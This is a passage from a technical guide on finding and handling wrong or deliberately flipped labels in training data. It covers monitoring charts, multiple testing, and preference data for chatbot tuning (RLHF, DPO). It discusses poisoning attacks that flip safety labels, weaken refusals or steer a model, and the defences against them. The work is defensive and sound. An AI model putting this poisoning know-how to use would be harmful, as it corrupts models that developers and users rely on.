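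Evans and G'Sell resampled real patient data to simulate a jump in dengue from 30% to 68% of patients. The chart, which gave one false alarm per 500 patients on average, took about 12 patients to detect the jump when it used the true diagnoses and about 26 when it used the classifier's probabilities. Detection took longer when the share of patients with dengue rose gradually over 100 patients.

This method is poorly suited to finding bad labels because it doesn't use the labels. If someone flips every label from Monday onwards and the inputs stay the same, it won't detect the change. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022) point out in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* that a change only in how labels depend on inputs can't be identified from the inputs. Applying the label-shift assumption to the annotators' labels doesn't help either, because flipping violates it. Once someone has relabelled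 safe replies as "unsafe", the replies with that label look different from before.

The method can also miss a change in the inputs if the classes themselves change. In one simulation, Evans and G'Sell raised the share of a class from 40% to 70% and moved the two classes past each other in feature space. The method took 541 observations on average to raise an alarm, longer than the 500 it would have taken with no change. A chart that used the true likelihood ratio took 29.

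Still, a team can run this method alongside a chart of the labels. If the label chart raises an alarm and the input chart does not, that is some evidence that the labelling or the instructions changed.

### False alarms from many tests

A team that tests 40 annotators every week for 50 weeks runs 2,000 tests. At the 1% level, it should expect about 20 false alarms even if no annotator's labeling changes. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk of any false alarm by the number of tests, so to keep that risk below 5%, the team must run each test at a level of 0.05/2,000, or 0.0025%.

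The correction makes real changes much harder to catch. If each annotator labels 200 replies a week and usually marks 5% of them "unsafe", it takes at least 19 "unsafe" labels to flag an annotator at the 1% level, and at least 26 after the correction. An annotator whose share doubles to 10% has a 63% chance of reaching 19 in a given week, but only a 10% chance of reaching 26.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false. The team sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th value is at most *kq*/*m*, where *q* is the acceptable share. It then flags the *k* smallest. For example, if the team runs 2,000 tests with *q* = 10% and the tenth-smallest p-value is 0.0004, it can flag at least ten annotator-weeks, because 0.0004 is below 10 × 0.1/2,000 = 0.0005.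 The procedure suits a team that only wants to review the flagged work and can tolerate a few wasted reviews.

Correcting for multiple charts adds less delay with CUSUM, because its threshold grows with the logarithm of the number of charts. A team running 40 charts instead of one can raise the threshold from ln(1000) to ln(40,000), or 10.6. The delay in detecting a rise from 5% to 10% then grows from about 330 labels to 510.

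Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, point out that if monitoring has no end date, a chart with a finite average time to a false alarm will eventually raise one. If nobody has changed and the team stops to report at that moment, every flag in its report is false, so the false discovery rate is 100%. Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose limiting the error rate per unit of expected monitoring time instead. A team that accepts a false discovery rate of 10% over an expected 50 weeks would set the limit at 0.1/50 = 0.002 per week. If nothing changes, the first false alarm then takes at least 500 weeks on average.

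Repeating an ordinary test after every label causes many false alarms. When Li ran a rolling test at the 5% level on the scores of the fixed items, it raised false alarms in 75% of the runs where nothing changed. Li's own method, which allows for continuous checking, did so in 3%. Successive rolling tests share nearly all their data, so each adds only a small chance of a new false alarm, but these chances add up over hundreds of tests. Cobb and Van Looveren warn that this overlap also makes it hard to calculate the true false-alarm rate from the level of a single test.

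### Baselines that move

Many monitoring systems compare each batch with the average of the last few, so that the baseline adjusts to real changes in the inputs. But the baseline also adjusts to a slow decline in labelling quality. Suppose the share of "unsafe" labels rises by a quarter of a point with each batch of 1,000, from 5% to 10% over 20 batches. Each batch is only about 0.6 points above the average of the previous four. That is less than one standard deviation, so the test will probably never raise an alarm.

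The tenth batch should contain about 75 "unsafe" labels, which is 3.6 standard deviations above what a fixed baseline of 5% predicts. A CUSUM chart with the same baseline, tuned to detect a rise to 6%, should raise an alarm sooner, during the seventh batch. An attacker can exploit a moving baseline by raising the rate slowly, but the same slow rise can happen when labelers get tired or their idea of what "unsafe" means gradually changes.

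A fixed baseline has to be accurate. An estimate from 1,000 labels has a standard error of 0.7 points, which is too large for a chart meant to detect a one-point rise. Reducing the error to 0.2 points takes about 12,000 labels. A fixed baseline also becomes outdated when the inputs or the instructions change. The team can then set a new one, but it should check a sample of recent labels first and record the decision, rather than let the software reset the baseline automatically. Teams that compare labels with the predictions of an unchanged model need to reset the baseline less often, because the expected share already adjusts to changes in the inputs.

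## Checking preference labels and user feedback

A preference label records which of two model responses someone judged better. Developers use these labels to train chatbots in qualities such as helpfulness and tact, for which nobody can write down one correct answer. The checks described so far depend on a correct answer, on several people labelling the same item, or on a reliable record of who labelled what. Preference data often lack all three. Some checks still work, but they miss more bad labels than they would in a set of photographs labelled as cars or trucks.

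### How a choice trains a model

Most training methods use the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a hidden score, called its reward, and assumes that the probability of someone preferring response A to response B is

P(A over B) = exp(*r*_A) / (exp(*r*_A) + exp(*r*_B)) = σ(*r*_A − *r*_B)

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)). Only the difference between the rewards matters. If A has a reward of 2 and B has a reward of 1, people should prefer A with probability σ(1) = 0.73.

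In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer first trains a reward model, a network that predicts a response's reward. Training reduces the loss −log σ(*r*_chosen − *r*_rejected). In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the label marks A as better and 1.31 if the label is flipped. The developer then tunes the chatbot to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and tunes the chatbot on the pairs directly. It uses the same loss, but the reward of a response *y* is now

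*r*(*y*) = β × log(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*))

Here π(*y*) is the chatbot's current probability of giving response *y*, π_ref(*y*) is its probability of doing so before tuning, and β is a constant. Suppose β is 0.1, and tuning has so far raised the log-probability of A by 4 and lowered that of B by 6. The rewards are then 0.4 for A and −0.6 for B. They differ by 1, so the losses are the same as above.

As with a classifier, each label pushes the model with a strength equal to the probability the model gives the other answer. Here that is 0.27 for the correct label and 0.73 for the flipped one. A flipped label therefore pushes hardest on pairs the model already ranks correctly.

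### Why the earlier checks weaken

Honest people often disagree about which response is better. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two experts made the same choice 71.4% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.50 on law and regulation but only 0.35 on the arts. In *AttuneBench* (2026), which covers emotional conversations, the three annotators agreed on 57.6% of choices on average, and two of them agreed slightly less often than expected by chance.

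Some datasets report much higher agreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) gives a kappa of 0.89 for 40,476 pairs, using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. But such figures can depend on filtering. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the team kept only the three annotators, out of up to five, who agreed most on each item, and the labelling company reviewed the results. Agreement also depends on the responses, and *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that it was lower when the systems being compared were close in quality.

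Low agreement makes dishonest annotators harder to notice. Suppose two honest annotators agree on a share *A* of pairs, and a third reverses a random share *f* of otherwise honest choices. The third annotator will agree with each of the others on a share

*A* − *f*(2*A* − 1)

If *A* is 71.4%, reversing a tenth of the choices lowers agreement by only 4.3 points. Detecting that drop with the same 1% false-alarm rate and 90% power takes about 1,500 shared pairs, according to the sample-size formula for gold items. On photographs where each honest annotator is wrong 5% of the time, the same reversals would lower agreement from 90.5% to 82.4%, and about 210 shared items would be enough to detect the drop.

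Most preference pairs get a single judgement, so the Dawid-Skene model has nothing to compare. Cai and Li (2025) point out in *Users as Annotators* that feedback from users is even harder to check. Users write their own prompts, so a platform can't easily give them gold items or make them judge a pair twice. It may also have no information about a user beyond a handful of votes.

### Repeated and order-swapped pairs

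Hidden repeats also work for paid annotators who judge pairs of responses, and the team can swap the order of each pair the second time. Swapping catches annotators who always pick the response on the left, whom an ordinary repeat would miss.

| Annotator | Changes choice, same order | Changes choice, order swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the left response | 0% | 100% |
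| Always picks the longer response | 0% | 0% |
| Always picks the worse response | 0% | 0% |

The check misses the last two annotators because their rule doesn't depend on position. Honest annotators often change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% for pairs where they had first called one response "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". If honest annotators change 32% of their choices and random clickers change 50%, telling them apart takes about 92 repeated pairs per annotator at the same error rates as before. Repeating only the pairs with a clear first preference should reduce that number.

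*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found no significant preference among annotators for the first or second response, so an annotator who habitually picks the same position may stand out. It also found that annotators who went back and forth between the responses at least twice disagreed with each other more often, probably because the choice was close rather than because they were careless.

Pairs of identical responses are easy to add as a check when annotators can answer "about the same". *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which had people rate how similar two responses were, included identical pairs and also repeated some pairs later with the responses in reverse order. Raters gave the identical pairs the top rating in 46 of 48 judgements. Identical pairs can expose annotators who aren't reading, but a saboteur who reads the responses will recognise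 the check.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looks for inconsistency in two existing datasets that use scores instead of choices. In PRISM, where people score chatbot responses, one person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Among 683 pairs of very similar items scored by the same person, 19.9% had scores that differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers examined 44 of these cases in which the prompt and response were identical. They attributed 25 to the lack of any real opinion and 14 to opinions formed on the spot.

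In the second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful a request was. The share of inconsistent pairs was 35.7%, which overstates the inconsistency because the researchers judged one request to be more harmful in four of the seven pairs of similar requests, so different scores were appropriate. On the three pairs with equivalent meaning, about 29% of the scores differed by more than 15 points.

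Removing the inconsistent annotators would have changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as evidence that inconsistency makes the combined ratings too permissive. But someone who scores every request 100 is perfectly consistent, so consistency and high scores may be linked partly because strict annotators have less room to vary. Filtering annotators by consistency could therefore favor strict ones.

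Repeats also can't show that two annotators understand the question differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean comforting, each can still be completely consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they interpret the criteria, or comparing groups of annotators statistically.

### Cycles

If an annotator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of rewards fits all three choices, because A's reward would have to be higher than itself. Finding such a cycle requires a judgement on each pair among three responses to the same prompt, but it doesn't require repeated judgements or known correct answers.

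If an annotator has a clear ranking and makes independent mistakes on a share *e* of comparisons, the probability of a cycle is *e*(1 − *e*). This is 9% for a 10% error rate and 25% for random clicking. Someone who reverses every choice never produces a cycle, because the reversed choices still form a consistent ranking.

Most mistakes don't cause a cycle either. With a 10% error rate, 27% of triples contain at least one mistake, but only a third of those form a cycle. If the true order is A, B, C and the annotator wrongly puts B above A, the three choices still give a consistent ranking of B, A, C. When a cycle appears, it doesn't show which of the three choices was wrong.

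Close calls produce cycles too. If an honest annotator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, about 13% of the triples will be cycles. A team should therefore compare cycle rates among annotators who judged similar material, instead of treating each cycle as an error. It should also look for cycles only within one person's choices. Three people with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB are each consistent, but by majority vote A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

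### Comparing choices on similar pairs

When nobody else has judged the same pair, a team can compare an annotator's choices with other people's choices on similar pairs. The pairs need to pose a similar choice, because even when two pairs are about the same medicine, the responses may differ in tone in one pair and in accuracy in the other. The team can look for pairs with similar prompt features and a similar difference between the two responses' features.

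Suppose that in some pairs one response refuses a medical question and the other answers it, and that annotators choose the refusal 70% of the time. Someone who judges 40 such pairs should choose about 28 refusals, with a standard deviation of 2.9. Choosing only 12 is 5.5 standard deviations below that, far too large a gap to be chance. But the gap doesn't prove bad faith, because a nurse who thinks chatbots refuse too often might choose the same way as an attacker who wants to weaken the refusals.

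This check also needs many choices per person. Among 1,000 honest accounts that each judge five such pairs, about two would never choose the refusal, just by chance. The check can therefore miss ten accounts that each reverse five choices, though it would catch one account that reversed 50.

For users, Cai and Li propose a comparison that doesn't require similar prompts. The platform takes one response from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one, and records how often each user prefers the stronger model. If attentive users do so with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η does so with probability

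1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

An η of 1 means the user always judges carefully, and an η of 0 means the user always picks at random. If μ is 0.74, the stronger model should win 74% of a careful user's votes and 50% of a careless user's. Telling careful users from careless ones takes about 48 votes per user at the same error rates as before.

The platform also needs to know μ from another source, such as a few dozen pairs judged by experts. Otherwise it can't distinguish a careful user with μ = 0.6 from a mostly careless one with μ = 1 and η = 0.2, since both would choose the stronger model 60% of the time.

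Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 votes each, using a reward model to make the careful choices. They tuned a chatbot on the votes of the 80% of users who seemed most attentive, and measured how often its responses beat those of the untuned model. With μ = 0.74, this filter raised the win rate from 60% to 64%; the rate would have been 67% if the platform had known each user's true attentiveness. When both responses came from the same model, μ was 0.5 and the filter had no effect.

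A user who votes honestly on most topics and dishonestly on one will look attentive, so the method mainly catches carelessness. Dishonest votes can do lasting damage. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that feedback from ordinary users is enough to implant false claims in a model.

### Disagreement with reward models

A team can also score its pairs with existing reward models and flag the pairs where the rejected response gets the higher reward. A reward model trained on the same labels will partly reproduce their errors, so several models trained on other data are better. If six models each misranked 20% of the correctly labeled pairs, independently of one another, at least four would misrank the same pair only 1.7% of the time.

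Different language models make overlapping mistakes, for instance because many of them are biased towards long answers. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs, while language models agreed with one another on more than 90%. Some of that extra agreement may come from shared biases. A committee of models will miss wrong labels that match those biases, and it will flag correct labels that depend on expertise or preferences that the models lack.

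*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 ways of cleaning preference data in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. Some methods had GPT-4o judge the responses, some used reward models, and others used signs of quality such as prompt complexity. In the main test, Yeh and Li cleaned four public datasets with each method and used DPO to tune Llama3-8B on each cleaned dataset. A separate reward model then scored the tuned model's responses.

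Five of the checks had two versions, one that removed the flagged pairs and one that flipped their labels. Each cell below shows the average score after removal, then after flipping.

| Check | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o as the only judge | 6.11 / 5.77 | 4.19 / 3.99 | 6.93 / 5.75 | 5.66 / 5.30 |
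| Reward models trained on the same labels | 6.33 / 5.25 | 3.89 / 4.11 | 6.48 / 6.13 | 6.53 / 5.21 |
| All six outside reward models disagree | 6.28 / 6.84 | 4.05 / 4.02 | 3.27 / 3.20 | 5.21 / 5.37 |
| Most of the six disagree | 7.29 / 7.01 | 4.25 / 4.03 | 8.48 / 3.18 | 6.83 / 5.46 |
| How much the prompt helps predict each response | 5.82 / 5.33 | 3.99 / 4.07 | 7.11 / 5.23 | 6.75 / 5.50 |

Removal scored higher than flipping in 16 of the 20 comparisons. It beat no cleaning in 13, while flipping did so in only three. One reason is that flipping a correct label creates a new error. If 40 of 100 flagged labels are wrong, flipping all of them corrects 40 and spoils 60, whereas removal only loses the 60 correct ones. Another is that many flagged pairs had problems other than the label. Yeh and Li looked at 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2 and found many vague prompts, such as plain greetings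 or requests that left out necessary data. When both responses to such a prompt are poor, neither the original label nor the flipped one is very informative.

Removing pairs on which most of the six reward models contradicted the label gave the highest average score on all four datasets. Yeh and Li credit the diversity of the judges. They argue that when both responses are equally bad, a single judge keeps the pair about half the time, while a committee's mixed votes make removal more likely. But under the rule they describe, six models voting at random would remove only 34% of these pairs, because at least four must contradict the label, while a single judge would remove about half.

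The fourth row of scores is another reason for doubt. It uses the same six models but flags only the pairs where all six disagree with the label. Removing only these pairs halved the score on PKU-SafeRLHF, but the majority rule, which removes them along with others, raised it by a third. A difference that large suggests that the outcome depends on more than how many bad labels remain. Diverse judges helped under the majority rule, but using several judges wasn't enough by itself.

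The majority rule also worked fairly well in other settings. Across eight training algorithms and four datasets, removal by majority vote raised the average score in 30 of 32 cases. Across five base models, it did so in 15 of 20 cases, but on HelpSteer2 it raised the score for only two of the five models. The scores come from another reward model, which may tend to score responses the way the committee does. GPT-4o also favoured the models trained on cleaned data, rating their responses better or tied in 65–77% of comparisons in the main test.

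Nobody knows which labels in these datasets are wrong, so Yeh and Li could not measure precision or recall. They measured whether cleaning the data produced a better model. A better model is often what a team wants, but this measure doesn't show how many flipped labels a check would find.

### Finding the pairs that matter for safety

A reward model's score doesn't show why it prefers a response. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looked inside the reward model to find pairs whose labels conflict with its idea of safety:

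1. They trained a reward model on about 102,000 pairs, mostly about safety.
2. They trained a sparse autoencoder on its internal activity. This is a second network that describes each internal state using at most 64 of 16,384 features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea. One feature responds to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content.
3. For each feature, they compared its total activity in chosen responses, *h*⁺, with its total activity in rejected ones, *h*⁻. The feature's score is (*h*⁺ − *h*⁻)/(*h*⁺ + *h*⁻ + *C*), where *C* is a constant that stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores.
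4. GPT-4o rated how relevant the highest-ranking features were to safety, and the researchers kept the 32 that got the top rating.
5. For each response, they added up the activity of the safe features, subtracted that of the unsafe ones and divided by the response's length. A pair's score is the result for the chosen response minus the result for the rejected one.

Suppose the chosen response has a safe activity of 12 and an unsafe activity of 2 over 50 tokens (words or parts of words), so its score is (12 − 2) / 50 = 0.2. The rejected response has 3 and 9 over 30 tokens, so its score is (3 − 9) / 30 = −0.2. The pair's score is the difference, 0.4. If someone flips the label, the pair's score becomes −0.4, so flipped labels on clear safety questions end up at the bottom of the ranking.

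Removing the lowest-scoring 4% of pairs and retraining raised the reward model's accuracy on a safety benchmark from 92.3% to 94.2%, and a larger model's from 94.9% to 96.5%. Removing a random 4% gave 93.0% and 94.3%, so the method beat random removal by one to two points. Removing up to 10% brought no further gain, probably because the lowest-scoring pairs also include unusual but correct labels. The highest-scoring pairs need protection too, because flipped labels there would most damage the model's safety.

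The score is of little use for finding errors unrelated to safety. It also relies on features from a reward model trained on the suspect labels, so if someone flipped the labels on most pairs about one rare hazard, the remaining correct labels could look suspicious.

### Limiting the damage without finding the flips

A team can also reduce the damage from flipped labels without trying to identify them. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) remove the pairs whose labels could affect training the most, whether or not anyone has flipped those labels.

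In the first example of this section, the correct label pushed towards A with a strength of 0.27 and the flipped one pushed towards B with a strength of 0.73. These two numbers always add up to 1, whatever the rewards. If each response has fixed features ψ and training only adjusts their weights, flipping a label therefore changes the training step by a fixed amount:

*s* = β × ‖ψ(A) − ψ(B)‖

The double bars stand for the length of the difference. Flipping a label matters more when the two responses' features differ more. Since the length is the same whichever response is subtracted from the other, the team can calculate *s* before training without knowing which label is right. For the same reason, *s* is not evidence that a label is wrong.

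The team sets *K*, the largest number of flips it wants to guard against. Hard trimming deletes the *K* pairs with the highest *s*. Soft trimming keeps those pairs but reduces their weight, most of all for pairs with the highest *s*. Yang and colleagues also tested both methods with regularisation, a penalty for moving far from the starting model, and proved limits on the damage any *K* flips could do.

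The experiment used 160,000 pairs from Reddit with 48,000 of the labels (30%) flipped, which the paper describes as a severe stress test. The table shows how far each trained model is from one trained with plain DPO on the correct labels, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence over 100 candidate responses per prompt. A value of 0 means no difference.

| Training method | Random flips | Flips on the pairs with the highest *s* | Flips chosen to steer the model |
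|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Hard trimming | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft trimming | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Regularisation only | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Hard trimming and regularisation | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft trimming and regularisation | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Correction for random flips | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Hard trimming did best in the second column, where it deleted exactly the pairs that the attacker had flipped. When the attacker chose flips to steer the model in a particular direction, trimming deleted only 42% of the flipped pairs. Trimming alone then did worse than no defence, because it also deleted many honest labels that opposed the attack. Regularisation produced most of the improvement against this attack, and trimming added a little more. Two existing methods designed for changes in the data, rather than for flipped labels,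 did slightly better still, at 0.103 and 0.107.

The method in the last row corrects the loss for a known rate of random flips. It performed best of all the methods when the flips were random but far worse than plain DPO when they were chosen, so assuming that errors are random is risky.

Trimming changes the model even when nobody flips labels. On clean data, with *K* set to 48,000, hard trimming discarded 30% of the honest pairs and moved the model by 0.018. Soft trimming moved it by 0.007, although it removed weight equivalent to deleting about 30,000 pairs. Regularisation moved it further, by 0.069. In a smaller test on the same Reddit data, with 5% of labels flipped to steer the model, both trimming methods with regularisation left the model twice as far from the clean model as plain DPO did. With 20% flipped, they left it about half as far. For a team that expects few flips, this defence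 may therefore do more harm than the attack.

The features also determine which flips count as dangerous. In the main experiment, 35,256 pairs had an *s* of zero because the two responses had identical features. This probably happened because the program read only the first 256 tokens of the prompt and response together, so a long prompt left no room for the response. A chatbot that reads the whole text could still learn from a flipped label on such a pair.

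In a real chatbot, training changes the features as well as their weights, so *s* changes too. Yang and colleagues tested a small network that behaves this way, with 30% of the labels flipped to steer it. The distance from the clean model was 0.213 with plain DPO, 0.297 with hard trimming, and 0.115 with hard trimming and regularisation. Recalculating *s* every 500 training steps reduced the distance for hard trimming with regularisation to 0.106. They have not tested the defence on a full language model.

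## Deciding what to do with a flag

All of these checks flag suspicious labels or annotators, but many of the flags may be wrong. The team's next step should depend on how many flags are likely to be right and how much harm a wrong decision would do.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose someone has flipped 500 of 100,000 labels. A detector with 90% recall flags 450 of them. If its false-positive rate is 5%, it also flags 4,975 of the 99,500 correct labels. Its precision is then 450/5,425, or 8.3%, so a reviewer must check about 12 flags to find one flipped label.

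It is easier to see what would help by writing the same calculation in odds:

odds that a flagged label is wrong = odds before the check × recall / false-positive rate

Here the odds before the check are 500 to 99,500, or 1 to 199. The check multiplies them by 0.90/0.05 = 18, which gives 18 to 199. A stricter threshold or a second check can raise the multiplier.

| Rule for flagging | Flipped labels flagged | Correct labels flagged | Precision |
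|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 450 | 4,975 | 8.3% |
| Stricter threshold, with 60% recall and 0.5% false positives | 300 | 498 | 38% |
| Two independent checks both flag the label | 405 | 249 | 62% |
| At least one of the two flags it | 495 | 9,701 | 4.9% |
| Both flag it, but they share half of their false alarms and 95% of their correct flags | 428 | 2,488 | 15% |

If two checks are independent, meaning their mistakes are unrelated, a flag from the second multiplies the odds by 18 again. Requiring both flags then finds more flipped labels than the stricter threshold and raises fewer false alarms. In the last row, the checks share so many mistakes that the second adds little.

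Two scores from the same model usually share mistakes. For example, the loss and the logit margin come from the same predicted probabilities. If the training data contain hardly any trucks photographed from above, both scores may make a correct "truck" label on such a photograph look wrong.

Li and colleagues compared three scores from one trained model: the loss, the size of its gradient, and the self-influence, which estimates how much training on an example changes the loss on that same example. Across eight combinations of network and labels, the AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, but the three scores' AUROCs never differed by more than 0.023 on the same combination. Scores with equal AUROCs can flag different labels, but these three all shrink as the model memorises a label, so they all miss the same memorised errors.

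Different methods can also share mistakes if they use the same features. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd, 2026) applied three methods to 870,514 apps labelled "removed" or "stable". One looked for unusual apps within each class, one compared each app with its neighbours, and one compared each label with a classifier's prediction. All three flagged the same 7,598 apps. But they all relied on the same store data, such as permissions and ratings, so all three could flag a correctly labelled app with unusual data. Evidence from a different source, such as a hidden repeat or an edit in the log, is more likely to be independent.

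A team can test whether two checks are independent by running them on labels that reviewers have confirmed as correct. If each check flags 5% of 2,000 such labels, independent checks should have about five flagged labels in common. If they have 60 in common, their agreement is much weaker evidence of a wrong label than the third row of the table suggests.

### How to review the flagged labels

1. Rank the flags by the probability that the label is wrong, multiplied by the harm a wrong label would do.
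2. Show reviewers the item and the instructions, but hide the original label, the annotator's identity and the suspicion score.
3. Mix in a random sample of unflagged labels, without telling reviewers which they are.
4. Change a label only if two reviewers independently give the same new answer.
5. Record the cause of each confirmed error, including "unknown".

Ranking flags only by the probability that the label is wrong can put minor errors ahead of harmful ones. Suppose a reply that explains how to make a weapon is labeled "safe", with a 10% chance that the label is wrong, and a mildly rude reply has the same label with a 60% chance. If the team judges the first error to be 50 times as harmful, multiplying probability by harm gives 0.1 × 50 = 5 for the weapon reply and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for the rude one. The 50 is a guess, but any figure above 6 would still rank the weapon reply first.

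Hiding the original label matters because people tend to accept an answer they are shown. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had annotators classify objects in photographs with and without seeing a proposed class. Seeing the proposal made annotators noticeably more likely to choose it for Pascal VOC images and for kitchen objects in COCO, but had almost no effect for KITTI's street scenes. A team usually won't know in advance whether its own data is prone to this effect.

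*A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) warns that reviewers who go through one annotator's work at a time quickly form an opinion of that annotator, and may then miss errors or judge good work too harshly. Mixing several annotators' work reduces this risk.

It is also better to hide a model's suggested correction until the reviewer has answered. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on difficult photographs where GPT-4o disagreed with trained annotators, who accepted or incorporated the model's answer in about half of the cases. The suggestions were clearly useful, but Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that model predictions may nudge annotators' decisions.

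The fourth step protects the correct labels. Suppose a task has two classes and each reviewer is wrong on 5% of items. If one reviewer checks the 5,425 flags and the team accepts every answer, the team corrects about 428 flipped labels but wrongly changes about 249 correct ones. That leaves 321 errors, down from 500, including the 50 flipped labels that the detector missed. If a second reviewer must agree before any change, the team corrects about 406 labels and wrongly changes about 12, which leaves 106 errors. The second reviewer only has to check the roughly 680 items where the first disagreed with the original label.

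### Estimating the errors that nobody flagged

In the example, 50 of the 94,575 unflagged labels are wrong, but the team doesn't know this. If it reviews a random 2,000 of them and finds one error, the estimated error rate is 0.05%, or about 47 missed errors in total. The review of flagged labels confirmed 450 flipped labels, so the estimated recall is 450/(450 + 47), or 91%.

An estimate based on a single error is very uncertain. The Wilson interval, which works better for rare events than the usual margin of error, is

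( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the error rate in the sample, *n* is the sample size and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.0005 and *n* = 2,000, the interval runs from 0.009% to 0.28%. That means between 8 and 267 missed errors, and a recall between 63% and 98%. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers made no mistakes. When errors are this rare, a few careless reviews could double the estimate, so a second person should confirm every error found in the sample.

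*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) found that only 18% of publications with human annotation reported an error rate. The median sample was 200 items and the median reported rate was 6%. Finding 12 errors in a sample of 200 gives a 95% confidence interval of 3.5% to 10.2% for the error rate. If a team only needs to know whether a batch is good enough, it can use acceptance sampling, which tests the batch against a limit instead of estimating its error rate. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) found that acceptance sampling can need up to 50% fewer items for the same statistical guarantees.

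A random sample can also reveal errors that no suspicion score covers, such as an object that nobody labelled. Penquitt and colleagues had experts look for unlabelled objects in 600 randomly chosen KITTI images. The original annotators had missed 41.5% of the visible objects, although this figure includes objects in areas they had deliberately left out. Only 2.6% of the original annotations had the wrong class.

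### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | When it is the right choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel | Reviewers can agree on the answer, especially for rare or important examples | Reviewers add new errors |
| Remove | Nobody can work out the answer, or there are plenty of similar examples | Rare classes and minority views shrink |
| Downweight | The team can't review the flags and isn't sure of them | Wrong labels keep some influence |
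| Clarify the guideline | Many annotators disagree in the same way | Old labels conflict with new ones unless the team relabels the affected items |

As with preference labels, automatically switching every flagged label makes the correct ones wrong. In a two-class task, switching all 5,425 flagged labels would raise the number of errors from 500 to 5,025. Switching reduces errors only if more than half of the flags are right. With more than two classes, the program must also choose the right replacement. Li and colleagues' audit proposed the true class for a median of 73% of wrong labels across 19 sets of experiments, and for 39% in the worst set. *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (Nguyen et al., 2026) reports that its automatic method still left roughly 8.5–10% of labels wrong in tests with several kinds of error.

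Removing all the flagged examples would leave 50 errors among 94,575 labels. It would also remove 5% of the correct labels, which would matter little if the loss were spread evenly, but both model-based and neighbour checks tend to flag rare classes more often, as described earlier. If a class has 300 correctly labelled examples and the detector flags 60% of them, removal leaves only 120, even though the 180 lost are a small part of the 4,975 false alarms. Chibane and colleagues warn that a minority class or group could disappear from the data.

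The same thing can happen to opinions. If one annotator in ten finds a joke offensive, most checks will treat that label as an error because the other nine disagree. Removing it makes it look as if no one found the joke offensive. The tests on known spammers showed that filtering by agreement can remove honest dissenters before it removes spammers. For questions of opinion, it is usually better to keep the whole distribution of answers and remove annotators only on evidence other than disagreement.

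A simple way to downweight a label is to multiply its weight in training by the probability that it is correct. A label flagged by the original detector has a 92% chance of being correct, so its weight only falls to 0.92, and the 450 flipped labels keep as much influence as 413 ordinary ones. If two independent checks flag a label, its weight falls to 0.38. Downweighting is therefore cautious when the flags are unreliable, but it also does little to reduce the influence of the errors.

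Clarifying the guideline often takes several rounds. Volkov and colleagues relabelled the validation set of ImageNet, a widely used photograph collection, and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. They had expected to write reliable guidelines in advance, using earlier studies of the dataset's problems. But annotators kept finding new cases, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun, so the team had to revise its definitions during the work and annotators had to go back to images they had already labelled. Storing the guideline version with each label limits this second pass to the labels that a change affects.

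### Testing whether the cleaning helped

To find out whether cleaning helped, the team can train one model on all the data, one on the cleaned data, and one after randomly removing as many examples from each class as cleaning removed. The third model shows how much of any change comes from having less data. Training each version several times shows how much the results vary by chance.

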